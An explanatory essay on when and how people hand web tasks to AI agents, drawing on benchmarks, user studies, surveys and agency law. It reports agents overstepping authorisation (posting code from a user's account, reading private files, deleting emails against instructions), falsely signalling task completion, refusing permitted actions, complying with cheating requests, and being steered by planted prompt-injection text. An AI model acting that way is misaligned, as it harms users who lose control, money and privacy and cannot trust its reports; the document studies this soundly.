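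Agents fail more often on longer web tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) found success rates near zero for most agents on long tasks that involved gathering and organising information. The test included two commercial AI browsers, ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, although newer models have since replaced the ones it used. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) also reports that success falls sharply with task length across several benchmarks. Small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, would finish about 62% of 24-step tasks (0.98²⁴) but only 38% of 48-step tasks. Real agents sometimes recover, so this is only a rough guide.

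None of these figures is specifically about actions that commit the user. The closest test, *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the spring, gave eight models 153 everyday tasks, such as purchases, reservations and applications, on 144 live websites. The researchers' software blocked the final request before it reached the site, so nobody received a real order. A person had already completed every task, so all of them were possible. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% overall and 23.1% of the travel tasks, though there were only about 13 of those. Current models would probably do better, but the results on researchers' own sites don't show by how much.

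Many of the ClawBench failures would have wasted the user's time without costing money. Sites' bot defences blocked the agents, or the agents refused harmless requests or stopped before the last step. A form with the wrong date also counts as a failure, and would cost money. A completion rate counts both kinds of failure the same way, so an agent that fails 40% of the time makes bad bookings less often than that.

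Scores can also understate what an agent achieved. In *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts at 100 everyday tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9%, working through files and apps rather than a browser. One task was to choose a restaurant that suited a whole party. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right one, but only 152 passed, mostly because the others did not name the files behind the choice. Nearly all the attempts would have satisfied someone who only needed a suitable restaurant. The same test checked for harmful steps, such as revealing a private calendar entry in an email to a clinic. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check.

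Agents appear to be better at finding information than at carrying out tasks. Vellum, a software company, quotes OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra of 91.5% on BrowseComp, which tests searching, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests carrying out business tasks across simulated apps. The two tests may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but a speaker at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair described a similar gap within one set of web tasks. Success fell by roughly half or more when agents working alone had to change something on a site instead of only reading it. When a person supervised the agent, it fell by about 10%.

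Users also can't rely on the agent to report whether it succeeded. In *WebPageBench* (2026), one agent signalled completion on every task, but checks of what had happened on the page confirmed 59%. Of another agent's 87 confirmed successes, 18 ended without a completion signal. The friends in Ghent could end up without a room because the agent wrongly reported a booking, or with two rooms because they assumed the booking had failed and tried again.

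### Ordinary users and their agents

Researchers write benchmark requests with a scoring rule in mind. To see how other people manage, Shome, Krishnan and Das watched 31 participants use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator (later merged into ChatGPT), for their paper *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025). The three tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional growth. Each participant attempted two of them, with 20 minutes for each. The researchers chose tasks they knew were doable. Most participants got reasonable results and were impressed, and holiday planning went best.

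Even so, Shome and colleagues identified five barriers. The agents' abilities did not match what participants expected. The agents were designed as if they already had users' trust, but gave users no reason to trust them. They did not adapt to the different ways people like to work, and they produced more messages than people could comfortably follow. They were also poor at recognising their own limits, so users could not rely on asking an agent whether it could do something.

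The participants were probably more at ease with such software than most people, since 20 of the 31 used generative AI daily or almost daily and 25 had a degree. Their holiday task ended with an itinerary rather than a purchase, so they ran into these problems while the agent was only giving them information and a misunderstanding would waste little more than time. The products have changed since 2025, and some of the barriers may be lower now.

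### One more tool, or something different in kind

The disagreement over software agents is older than language models. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether people should operate software directly, seeing the effect of each action, or delegate to programs that act for them. Shneiderman worried that users would lose control and responsibility. Maes thought software was becoming too complex for people to operate every part themselves.

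People who see a web agent as one more tool can point out that calculators caused alarm for decades, yet classes that used them lost no measurable skill on average. The features said to make agents different are not entirely new either. Navigation apps already choose routes, and they sent traffic through Leonia without the residents having a say. Public Health England's spreadsheet dropped thousands of Covid cases without anyone making a decision along the way. Human travel agents have long chosen hotels and bought tickets in their customers' names. The technology is also improving quickly. In 2025 the experienced programmer Simon Willison reported a "first success" at solving a real problem with a browser agent, and a year later the best agents could finish more than half the tasks in some demanding tests. On this view, people will learn what agents are bad at, as drivers learned that a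 navigation app may miss a closed road.

The opposing view is that discretion, a borrowed identity and an open environment are much riskier together than apart. When an agent has discretion, the user often has no single right answer to check the result against. Because the agent acts under the user's identity, a bad choice binds the user. And because it reads pages that strangers write, someone else can profit from steering it, whereas a seller can't make a calculator add wrongly. One way to steer an agent is prompt injection, which is text placed so that the agent takes it for an instruction. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) examined eight browser agents and warned that their weaknesses could do enormous harm to privacy, because of the tasks and information users entrust to them. The human travel agent is a weaker precedent than it looks, since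 a customer can complain to the agency or sue it, and the agency loses business if it books badly.

The prediction that people will learn an agent's limits seems too optimistic, because people learn a tool's limits when those limits are stable and the errors are visible. Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, tested agents from November 2025 onwards and warns that a task that failed in December may now work, while a new model may fail in a new way. An agent's errors can also stay hidden, so the friends may not discover a wrong date until they reach the hotel. People can still learn an agent's limits, but they would have to check results deliberately and relearn at least some of those limits after each major update.

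"One more tool" is a fair description of an agent when its task is only to inform the user. A list of hotels in Ghent may contain mistakes, but the user can check it against the hotels' own pages before acting on it. There is a much stronger case that an agent differs in kind from other tools when it can commit the user to something, such as a booking. However, the same product does both, and may move from informing to committing within a single request.

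People will probably misjudge agents in much the same ways they misjudged the older tools. A user whose agent finds good hotels may assume it also reads cancellation terms carefully, and a user who doesn't know what a room in Ghent costs is unlikely to question the price.

The reassuring results on calculators apply less well to web tasks. Those studies tested a tool that gives the same correct answer every time, and they measured skill rather than losses from a wrong action. Repeating a web task is also not a safe way to check the result, because an agent asked to repeat a booking may book a second room.

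## Deciding which tasks to hand over

An agent may be good enough to tidy an inbox but not to cancel a hotel room, even if it makes mistakes equally often at both. The user therefore has to decide what to hand over task by task, and sometimes step by step.

### What to ask about a task

Two obvious questions about a task are how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Even an alarming mistake may be easy to undo. If an AI tool moves £2,000 into the wrong one of the user's own savings accounts, the user can move it back in a minute. But a tactless email to a landlord can't be recalled, even though it costs nothing to send.

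How easily the user can check the result also matters. A user can see in seconds that a ticket is for Friday the 11th. But confirming that an agent found the cheapest of forty fares means repeating most of the search, so the user must either do most of the work anyway or trust the answer.

Some tasks depend heavily on taste or judgement. A request for "a quiet hotel with some character" has no right answer for an agent to look up, and many people only discover what they want by seeing the options. A shortlist suits such a request better than a finished booking.

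Finally, the user may want to do the task themselves. Someone who enjoys planning holidays gains little by handing the planning over, however good the agent is, and someone learning French may prefer to practise by writing to the hotel themselves, even if they make mistakes.

### The threshold for acting

A formula from research on LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar, combines how bad a mistake would be with how likely it is. LookOut used the words of each message to estimate how likely the user was to want an appointment. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out how high that probability should be before the program acted without being told to.

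There are four possible outcomes, because the program either acts or does nothing, and the user either wants the action or does not. Horvitz gave each outcome a value and compared the average result of acting with the average result of doing nothing. Let p be the chance that the action is right, b the gain from a right action and c the loss from a wrong one, both measured against doing nothing. Acting is better on average when

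p × b > (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + b)

Horvitz kept the four separate values, but the shorter version follows directly from them.

Suppose an agent archives emails. Each correct archiving saves the user 20 cents' worth of attention (30 seconds at $24 an hour), and each mistake costs 50 cents' worth of searching. The break-even threshold is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71% correct, which is five emails right for every two wrong.

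Now suppose a traveller has given up on a trip and asks the agent to cancel the non-refundable booking to recover a $10 breakfast charge. If the agent cancels the wrong booking, the traveller loses a $300 room. The threshold is 300 / 310, or about 97%, so the agent has to get 30 cancellations right for each one it gets wrong.

An agent that is right 90% of the time would leave its user an average of 13 cents better off per email and $21 worse off per cancellation. Even a user who trusts the agent exactly as much as its accuracy warrants should therefore hand over the emails but handle the cancellations personally.

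Being able to undo a mistake can matter more than a better agent. If the hotel restores cancelled bookings for a $5 fee and the traveller notices the mistake in time, c falls from $300 to $5 and the threshold drops from 97% to 33%. Horvitz also considered letting the program ask the user first, which is often the best choice when the probability is neither high nor low.

### What the formula leaves out

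Users rarely know the probability that the formula requires. Horvitz's p was the chance that the user wanted the action, but a web agent must also carry it out correctly. If it understands 95% of requests and carries out 95% of those properly, it is right only about 90% of the time. Benchmarks don't provide this probability either, because they average over other people's tasks.

The loss c is an average too, and people probably estimate it from the typical mistake. Suppose one in every thousand wrongly archived emails is a court summons, and missing it costs $500. That adds 50 cents to the average loss and raises the threshold from 71% to 83%. Dollar figures also don't reflect that $300 matters more to someone with only $400 in the bank, though Horvitz's original values could.

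Comparing delegation with doing nothing can also mislead, because the user would often do the task by hand, and people make mistakes too. If the traveller would cancel the right booking 99% of the time and the agent 97%, handing the job over costs an extra 2% of $300, or $6, on average. That is worth paying to avoid half an hour on hold.

The formula also leaves out other people's losses, such as those of a friend who arrives in Ghent to find no room. It doesn't account for permission either, so it can favour an action the user never authorised.

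### What "Intelligent AI Delegation" adds

The Google DeepMind framework by Tomašev and colleagues describes a task by eleven characteristics. Criticality, reversibility, verifiability and subjectivity correspond to the questions above. Others are not part of the simple threshold.

One factor is contextuality, which is how much background information the agent needs and how sensitive that information is. To choose a restaurant for a birthday, an agent may need the guests' diets, addresses and calendars. The guests lose some privacy even if the agent picks the perfect restaurant, but the formula includes only the harm from wrong actions.

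The framework also includes the overhead of delegating, such as specifying the task and verifying the result. For small, routine tasks, that overhead can exceed the value of the task. If delegating costs k each time, the threshold becomes (c + k) / (c + b). With 5 cents of overhead per email, the threshold for archiving rises from 71% to 79%. With 20 cents, the overhead cancels the whole gain, so no agent is reliable enough to be worth using.

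The most useful addition comes from Tomašev and colleagues, who propose dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each piece. For the Ghent weekend, an agent could list hotels under £250 with free cancellation for the friends to check. They would choose one themselves, because that is a matter of taste. Booking would be a separate decision with a higher threshold, so they would not have to accept or refuse the whole job at once.

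Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people should sometimes do tasks themselves that they could hand over to AI, so that they can still judge the results. The evidence on calculators and navigation apps is too uneven to show how much skill people would lose if they handed over every such task, but doing one occasionally is a precaution that takes little effort.

The framework is an untested proposal, and much of it concerns AI agents that hire one another in online markets. It gives no method for weighing privacy against speed or overhead against risk, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a rule.

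### How people choose

Before AI agents were widely available, Lubars and Tan asked Americans how much of a task they would give to AI (*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, 2019). They collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to diagnosing cancer. Half the respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and half asking someone else to do it. Each rated a single task and chose one of four arrangements: no AI, a person leading with AI help, AI leading with human help, or full automation.

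Participants most often wanted a person to lead with AI help, and none of the 100 tasks had an average answer in favour of full automation. Trust in the machine's ability was the best predictor of willingness to delegate, with correlations of 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for other people's. The harm that a failure would do did not reliably correlate with willingness to delegate, although the threshold formula implies that it should matter a great deal. The study's design may partly explain this, because only five people in each half rated each task, and differences in how they used the scales could hide a weaker relationship.

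In some cases, wanting to do a task themselves seemed to affect whether people would hand it to AI. Respondents saw little risk in reading bedtime stories to their child but wanted to do it themselves, while they were fairly willing to let AI schedule an important business meeting. Each task had only five answers, too few to treat these examples as more than illustrations.

Lubars and Tan asked about imaginary AI, but the 20 computer science undergraduates in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) used a real agent, OpenClaw, which can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each student completed five tasks with made-up documents and a test email account, then rated each task from 1 to 5. The average ratings were as follows.

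| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students' trust depended on the task. They wanted the agent to ask first only before sending the email, and all 20 complained that it hadn't. They were relaxed about the assignment check, even though Pochampally and colleagues had rated it the highest-stakes task. The agent only told them which file to submit, so they could still look at the file themselves.

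Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction to the email "delegation regret". A user who feels it objects to the agent having acted beyond what the user would have authorised, rather than to the quality of the work. The email doesn't fit this definition neatly, because the students had asked the agent to send it. One admitted this but still thought a person should have reviewed the message first. The students seem to have realised only afterwards that they had wanted to read the draft. The agent overstepped more clearly in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that it had saved a file without telling them.

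The students also thought the email had gone worst of all the tasks, so its quality may explain some of the lost trust. Unlike the assignment check, the email was irreversible, reached another person and was a social act. The study can't show which of these differences mattered most, and its sample of 20 computer science students is narrow. Still, the study suggests that people writing a request are poor at predicting which steps they will later want to approve.

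Letting an agent send an email you haven't read is a different decision from accepting a draft after reading it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied these two kinds of decision separately in a quiz tournament. Over 24 matches, 23 experienced quiz players worked in teams with AI teammates chosen from a pool of 16.

In one type of round, a moderator read out a question clue by clue, and any player could interrupt with an answer. An AI teammate could interrupt on its own, and a wrong answer lost points and barred its whole team from answering that question. Players could prevent this only by muting the AI in advance, without knowing what it would say. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, which gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have given them. But players muted at the best moment only 9% of the time. In 73% of cases they muted too late, when the AI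 may already have lost them points. In the other 18% they muted too early, by an average of nearly ten questions in a round of twenty. One strong team muted so readily that it would have scored more by never muting its AI teammates.

In the other type of round, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI suggestions with explanations and confidence scores, and made a final choice. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, better than either the players or the AI managed alone. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.7% of cases and were misled by a wrong one in 1.5%. But when one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one, the players failed to switch about 61% of the time. In such disagreements, choosing the more confident AI's answer did about as well as tossing a coin.

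These players judged suggestions well once they could see them, but struggled to decide when to let the AI act unseen. They also learned after every question whether the AI had been right, while a user whose agent has booked a hotel for next month doesn't get that immediate feedback. The models were older ones such as GPT-4.1, and the question writers targeted known AI weaknesses, so the error rates are a poor guide to current agents. Deciding without seeing the output is probably still difficult.

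### Surveys of shoppers

Surveys about shopping agents seem to contradict one another. Much of the disagreement comes from what the pollsters asked.

The most favorable figure comes from Accenture's *Consumer Pulse Research 2026* (2026), in which 74% of people trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. The survey covered 25,590 people in 16 countries, according to Accenture's summary, *Talk to My AI Agent*. Because the question compares an agent with a friend, and many people would not want their best friend to shop for them, some who chose the agent may not trust it much. The figure's meaning changed as other outlets repeated it. The Diplomat's *Accenture study* (2026) presents the same 74% both as people ready to let an agent shop for them and as people who would trust an agent over a friend's recommendation.

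Other answers in the same survey were much less favorable. Only 32% of respondents would let an agent choose the final product within limits they had set, and about one in ten, as Hale reported, would already let one complete a purchase without approval.

Ipsos' *AI can shop for you. But will consumers let it?* (2026) gives a more cautious picture. In July 2026 the polling company asked 2,000 Canadians about AI shopping, apparently with groceries mainly in mind, and 26% said they would let AI make the final purchase decision. 61% would try a brand that AI suggested, compared with 90% for one suggested by a person they trusted. Ipsos got almost the same answers to the same questions in December 2024, despite the new products released in the 19 months between the surveys. Having both surveys gives better evidence on the trend than any single survey would.

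*Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 online shoppers published by the software company Commerce and PayPal Australia. While 63% were interested in trying an AI shopping agent, only 4% wanted AI help at the point of payment. The 4% figure probably understates how many would let AI help them pay, because few people feel they need help with paying.

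Adding conditions to a survey question also raises the share of people who say they would delegate. Visa Acceptance Solutions' *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index Agentic Edition* (2026) found that most consumers would let agents buy for them with "the right guardrails". Respondents could imagine whatever guardrails would satisfy them, so agreeing committed them to little. Fewer than four in ten would give an agent their saved payment details. IT Brief UK's *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (2026) reports that in a survey of 1,750 people in five European countries by the payments company Ecommpay, only 13.9% wanted an agent to complete purchases, even with their approval. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because one asked what people would allow and the other what they wanted, and the respondents lived in different countries.

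The sponsors' interests explain some of the gap, though they may influence the choice of headline more than the answers themselves. Accenture advises brands on preparing for AI agents, so it has a reason to emphasize consumers' enthusiasm. Payments companies, which can offer to supply the trust that consumers say is missing, published some of the most negative results. Checkout.com's *Consumer demand for AI shopping is forming fast* (2026) reports that 24% of consumers would never delegate purchases to AI. A company with different interests could have emphasized that about three-quarters had not ruled it out.

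Across the surveys, people are happier to take advice from an agent than to let it pay. The exceptions fit the threshold formula fairly well. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* describes a small group who would accept automatic payments, mainly for cheap or routine purchases or under strict preset rules. In Ecommpay's *Agentic commerce and consumer trust*, the most popular reassurance was that the agent would ask before buying (37.1%), followed by easy refunds (29.8%) and spending limits (25.5%). Refunds and limits both reduce the cost of a mistake. Only 7.6% said that a trusted brand would give them confidence.

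All of this concerns what people say they would do. They may answer differently once an agent has acted for them, like the students who asked an agent to send an email and then wished it had waited.

### Handing over too little

Companies that sell agents tend to treat reluctance to use them as a problem to overcome. Wharton (2026) calls it "psychological friction" in a guide to getting people to adopt agents. Some of the guide's advice, such as stating an agent's limits clearly and requiring approvals, would help users decide well. Other suggestions, such as giving the agent a name or reminding people of their full inboxes, would increase use without making the agent more reliable.

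Even so, reluctance to delegate can be a costly mistake. With the agent that archives emails correctly 90% of the time, each email the user handles personally costs an average of 13 cents in lost benefit. At 40 emails a day, that comes to about $1,900 a year, more than the price of six wrongly cancelled $300 rooms. A wrongly cancelled room leads to an angry phone call that people remember, whereas spending twenty minutes a day sorting email feels normal. People are therefore likely to notice the losses from delegating too much and overlook those from delegating too little.

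The right amount to delegate also depends on who is delegating. Having an agent cancel a room might be worth $10 to a traveller who finds booking sites easy, but $100 to someone with poor eyesight who would otherwise need a relative's help. With the same $300 at risk, the threshold falls from 97% to 75%, so an agent that is right 90% of the time would be a good choice only for the second traveller.

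## Stating the task, its purpose and its limits

A user who has decided to hand over a task still has to tell the agent what to do and how far it may go.

### What a request authorises

In an earlier edition of its rules for models, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files on a user's desktop when asked to tidy it. This does make the desktop tidier, but the user wanted to keep the files and didn't say so because most people wouldn't think they had to.

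A user who asks an agent to "book us a hotel in Ghent for the weekend" has not said whether it may open an account with a booking site, sign up for the site's newsletter to get 10% off, or give out a friend's date of birth. Nobody could list every forbidden action in advance, because a browser allows thousands of them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents that write software, points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the scope from context. It can then complete the task but still do damage by taking steps that make sense for the goal but that the user never approved.

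In older software, access settings set most of the limits. An employee's login opened some folders and not others, and the employee could usually assume they were allowed to use any folder they could open. A web agent in a logged-in browser can't assume this, because it can reach nearly everything the user can, including things it has no permission to use.

The law has long dealt with the same problem among people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, describes a relationship in which a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent's authority covers only what the principal asked for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it, as a reasonable agent would understand the principal's wishes. Someone asked to book a hotel room can therefore give the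 guest's name and accept ordinary booking terms without checking, but must ask before upgrading to a suite, even if it is a bargain and the guest would be delighted.

Keeping a limit private doesn't always protect the principal. If the principal gave the hotel good reason to think the agent had authority, the booking may bind the principal anyway.

The *Restatement* treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent, so the software owes nobody a duty. But the rule is still a good standard for judging what an AI agent does.

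### AuthorizationBench

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a test on this rule. They begin with an imagined user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent lists them, but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. All of these are unimportant, so the agent would pass a test that checked only for harm. But the user had asked only for suggestions, and the agent made the decision for her.

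The AuthorizationBench test describes each task by an "authorisation contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that fall outside the task. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task if it reports the right fix, and oversteps if it posts on the forum from the user's account. In the run the researchers describe, the agent did both, and its post included sensitive code.

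The researchers collected 44 real cases of overreach from sources such as online forums, news reports and research papers, and turned each into a task. They then varied the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent to produce 242 more. The resulting 286 tasks include 26 on travel and 34 on shopping. They ran every task on four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, which makes 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

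All the runs used simulated services. The AI agent could always finish the task without overstepping, but nothing technical prevented it from overstepping. A simulated user replied whenever the agent asked a question. Another model judged the runs and agreed with a human checker about overreach in 97 of 100. In one disagreement, a user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent some performance dates, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human checker thought this went too far and the judging model did not, so even a careful reader can be unsure what a short request allows.

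Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The best configuration did so in 10.5% and the worst in 26.6%.

| Comparison | Overreach | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Source of pressure (87 matched pairs of tasks) | Ordinary: 23.5% | Malicious: 17.6% |
| Direct harm from the overstep (91 matched pairs) | With harm: 17.9% | Without harm: 20.8% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

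Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 1,209 included an overstep, almost exactly the overall rate, so finishing it did not show that an agent had stayed within the task's limits. For some models, the rate varied with the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 19% in the third. The difference between harmful and harmless oversteps was small enough to be due to chance.

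The "ordinary pressures" are everyday situations. A user's old instruction stays in the agent's memory after the reason for it has gone. A shortcut takes one click instead of the eight in the proper procedure. An urgent-looking item appears next to the one the agent is supposed to handle, or somebody without authority says the user surely wouldn't mind. The malicious pressures were planted text that commanded a forbidden action, or forged documents that made it look permitted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority. That could explain the gap, but so could their choice of attacks, and a determined attacker would try more than one.

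The researchers found that the odds of overreach were 40% lower when the agent had asked the user, after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This association doesn't show that asking prevents overreach, because agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to notice, and they would then have been less likely to cross it anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of runs, against 8.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, yet it overreached slightly more often under ordinary pressure in the matched tasks (25.1% against 21.6%). Real users are also likely to be less careful than the simulated user, which knew the limit and had instructions to refuse every proposal that crossed it.

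The test by Zhang and colleagues can't support their claim that someone who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what they authorised, because every task in it was based on a known overstep. The researchers also hid the limit from the agents, so the figures apply to users who leave it unstated. Other features of the test lowered the estimate. It counted only the oversteps named in each contract, and runs lasted about five minutes, while a long task gives an agent more chances to overstep. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate of 19.2%.

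An agent can also err by doing too little, which AuthorizationBench does not measure. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites another test, AgentBoundary, which independently varied how risky an action looked and whether the user had allowed it. Models were good at blocking forbidden actions but often refused permitted ones that looked risky. Someone who wants an agent to cancel a booking may therefore have to say explicitly that the agent is allowed to do so.

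### What developers tell their models

A model's developer trains it to interpret requests in a certain way, and users can read roughly how. OpenAI describes its approach in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models should go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand what people intend, while remaining under human oversight.

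*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new text at length, in which OpenAI warns of two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases the user did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model may raise a consequence the user seems to have overlooked, but should leave the decision to the user. For example, it can point out that someone may regret an angry email, but should not treat that prediction as the person's decision not to send it. Similarly, if the cheapest hotel in Ghent is next to a motorway, the model should mention the noise rather than quietly book somewhere nicer.

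Context can narrow a request as well as widen it. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a user who mentions a pregnancy in one conversation and later, in another, asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message, even though it may well be the reason for the change.

OpenAI also expanded its guidance on side effects, the changes an agent makes on the way to its goal. It wants models to limit them, report them, and treat them as real even when a task looks like a test. Mowshowitz notes that this guidance is now "user-level", meaning a user can explicitly override it. This may change little in practice, because users could already authorise side effects, but it makes a phrase such as "do whatever it takes" riskier than it sounds.

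*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and the company uses the text in training. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and to look for the user's underlying goal and unstated standards. If a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug and it notices another, it should point out the second but not necessarily fix it. Anthropic also wants Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and to take special care before a destructive action, when pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

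OpenAI and Anthropic would probably want the same behaviour in most bookings, but they differ in what the model should rely on when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI starts from a chain of command, in which its own rules come before the developer's and the developer's before the user's. It argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of the social good, it would be deciding morality for everyone. Anthropic relies more on character, and wants Claude to act roughly as a conscientious professional would in its position. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened this contrast. OpenAI's approach makes it easier for a user to point to the rule an agent broke, while Anthropic's may work better in situations the rules don't cover. There is no good evidence yet on which produces less overreach.

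Both documents are statements of aims. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. Users should therefore treat these rules as a guide to how an agent is likely to fill the gaps in a request, and fill the important ones themselves.

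### Vague goals and cheating

Vague requests can also affect how the user behaves. In experiments for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025), participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

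In the first study, 597 people either reported the die rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Some gave the machine rules for what number to report for each possible roll. Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on, which ranged from honest to always reporting a six. The last group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
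|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By giving a machine explicit rules | About 75% |
| By choosing a machine's training data | About 50% |
| By setting a machine's goal | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

To cheat with explicit rules, a person has to write something like "when the die shows two, report six". With the dial, they can ask for profit and leave the misreporting to the machine. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating morally easier, because people can do it without thinking of themselves as cheats. The explanation is plausible, though the dial may exaggerate the effect. It had five settings between its two ends, and someone who chose a middle one without much thought presumably counted as a partial cheat.

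Instructions in ordinary language did not have the same effect as the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from human agents. The dial seems to have made people readier to cheat because it let them name a goal without naming the means.

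However, the language models complied with requests for full cheating much more often than the human agents did. Three of the four models tested carried out 98% of these requests and the fourth carried out 79%, while many human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. The most effective safeguard was adding an outright ban on misreporting the rolls to the end of the user's instructions. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may refuse more often.

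The stakes were only a few cents, but people face similar temptations when they delegate web tasks. A traveller who would be ashamed to type "tell the airline we waited six hours" might happily type "get as much compensation as you can", and an agent could take that as permission to exaggerate. Adding "state only what actually happened" removes that permission and makes the user decide whether they want an honest claim.

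### Rewriting a request

Suppose one of the two friends types, "Sort out a nice hotel in Ghent for our weekend, not too expensive." An agent could spend £400, choose a double bed for two people who wanted separate ones, or accept a non-refundable rate, all without clearly disobeying. Here is a better version.

> Book one hotel room in Ghent for two adults, with two beds, from Friday 11 to Sunday 13 June 2027. We want to walk around the old town and sleep well, so a quiet room within 20 minutes' walk of the centre matters more than breakfast or a pool. The total must be £250 or less, including taxes and fees, and we must be able to cancel for free until at least 4 June. If nothing meets every condition, show me the three closest options and don't book any of them. You may use my name, my email address and the card saved on the booking site. Don't buy extras, join any scheme, message anyone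 or change my other bookings. Before you pay, show me the hotel, dates, total price and cancellation terms, and wait for my answer. Ask me as well if the hotel wants any details about my friend. When you have a confirmation number, send it to me and stop. If a payment fails or you can't tell whether it went through, don't try again; stop and tell me.

The sentence about walking and sleeping gives the purpose, which helps the agent make choices the user did not foresee. If two hotels meet every condition but one is above a nightclub, the agent has a reason to choose the other. A purpose also limits what the agent should do with the user's information. Privacy law restricts the purposes for which companies may use personal data, but a user can set much narrower ones for a single task.

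The request replaces "not too expensive" with a limit on the total price, because a nightly price can leave out taxes and fees. It also ranks the user's wishes, so the agent has less reason to trade a condition away. Without the line about the three closest options, an agent that found nothing under £250 might decide that £265 was close enough.

Permissions matter as much as prohibitions because models often refuse authorised actions that look risky. An agent with explicit permission to use the saved card has less reason to give up at the payment page.

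The pause before payment guards against the delegation regret that students felt when an agent sent their email before they had read it. Asking the user to approve every click as well would add little protection and would probably teach them to approve without reading.

Users often don't tell an agent when to stop. In AuthorizationBench, a user asked for a quarterly target figure in the agent's workspace. One agent searched outside that workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps. Telling an agent not to retry a payment guards against a double booking.

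Writing a request like this takes several minutes, which is part of the overhead of delegating. It is worth the time when a mistake would be costly, or when the user can reuse the text by changing only the dates. Users who want to write less should probably still include the total price, the pause before payment and the condition for stopping, since those three prevent the most expensive mistakes.

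### Why written limits do not enforce themselves

A model reads an instruction such as "Don't change my other bookings" along with the web pages, messages and earlier steps of the task, and then chooses an action. It usually follows the instruction, but it can still use the cancel button. In early 2026, an agent deleted emails from a user's inbox despite an instruction to ask first.

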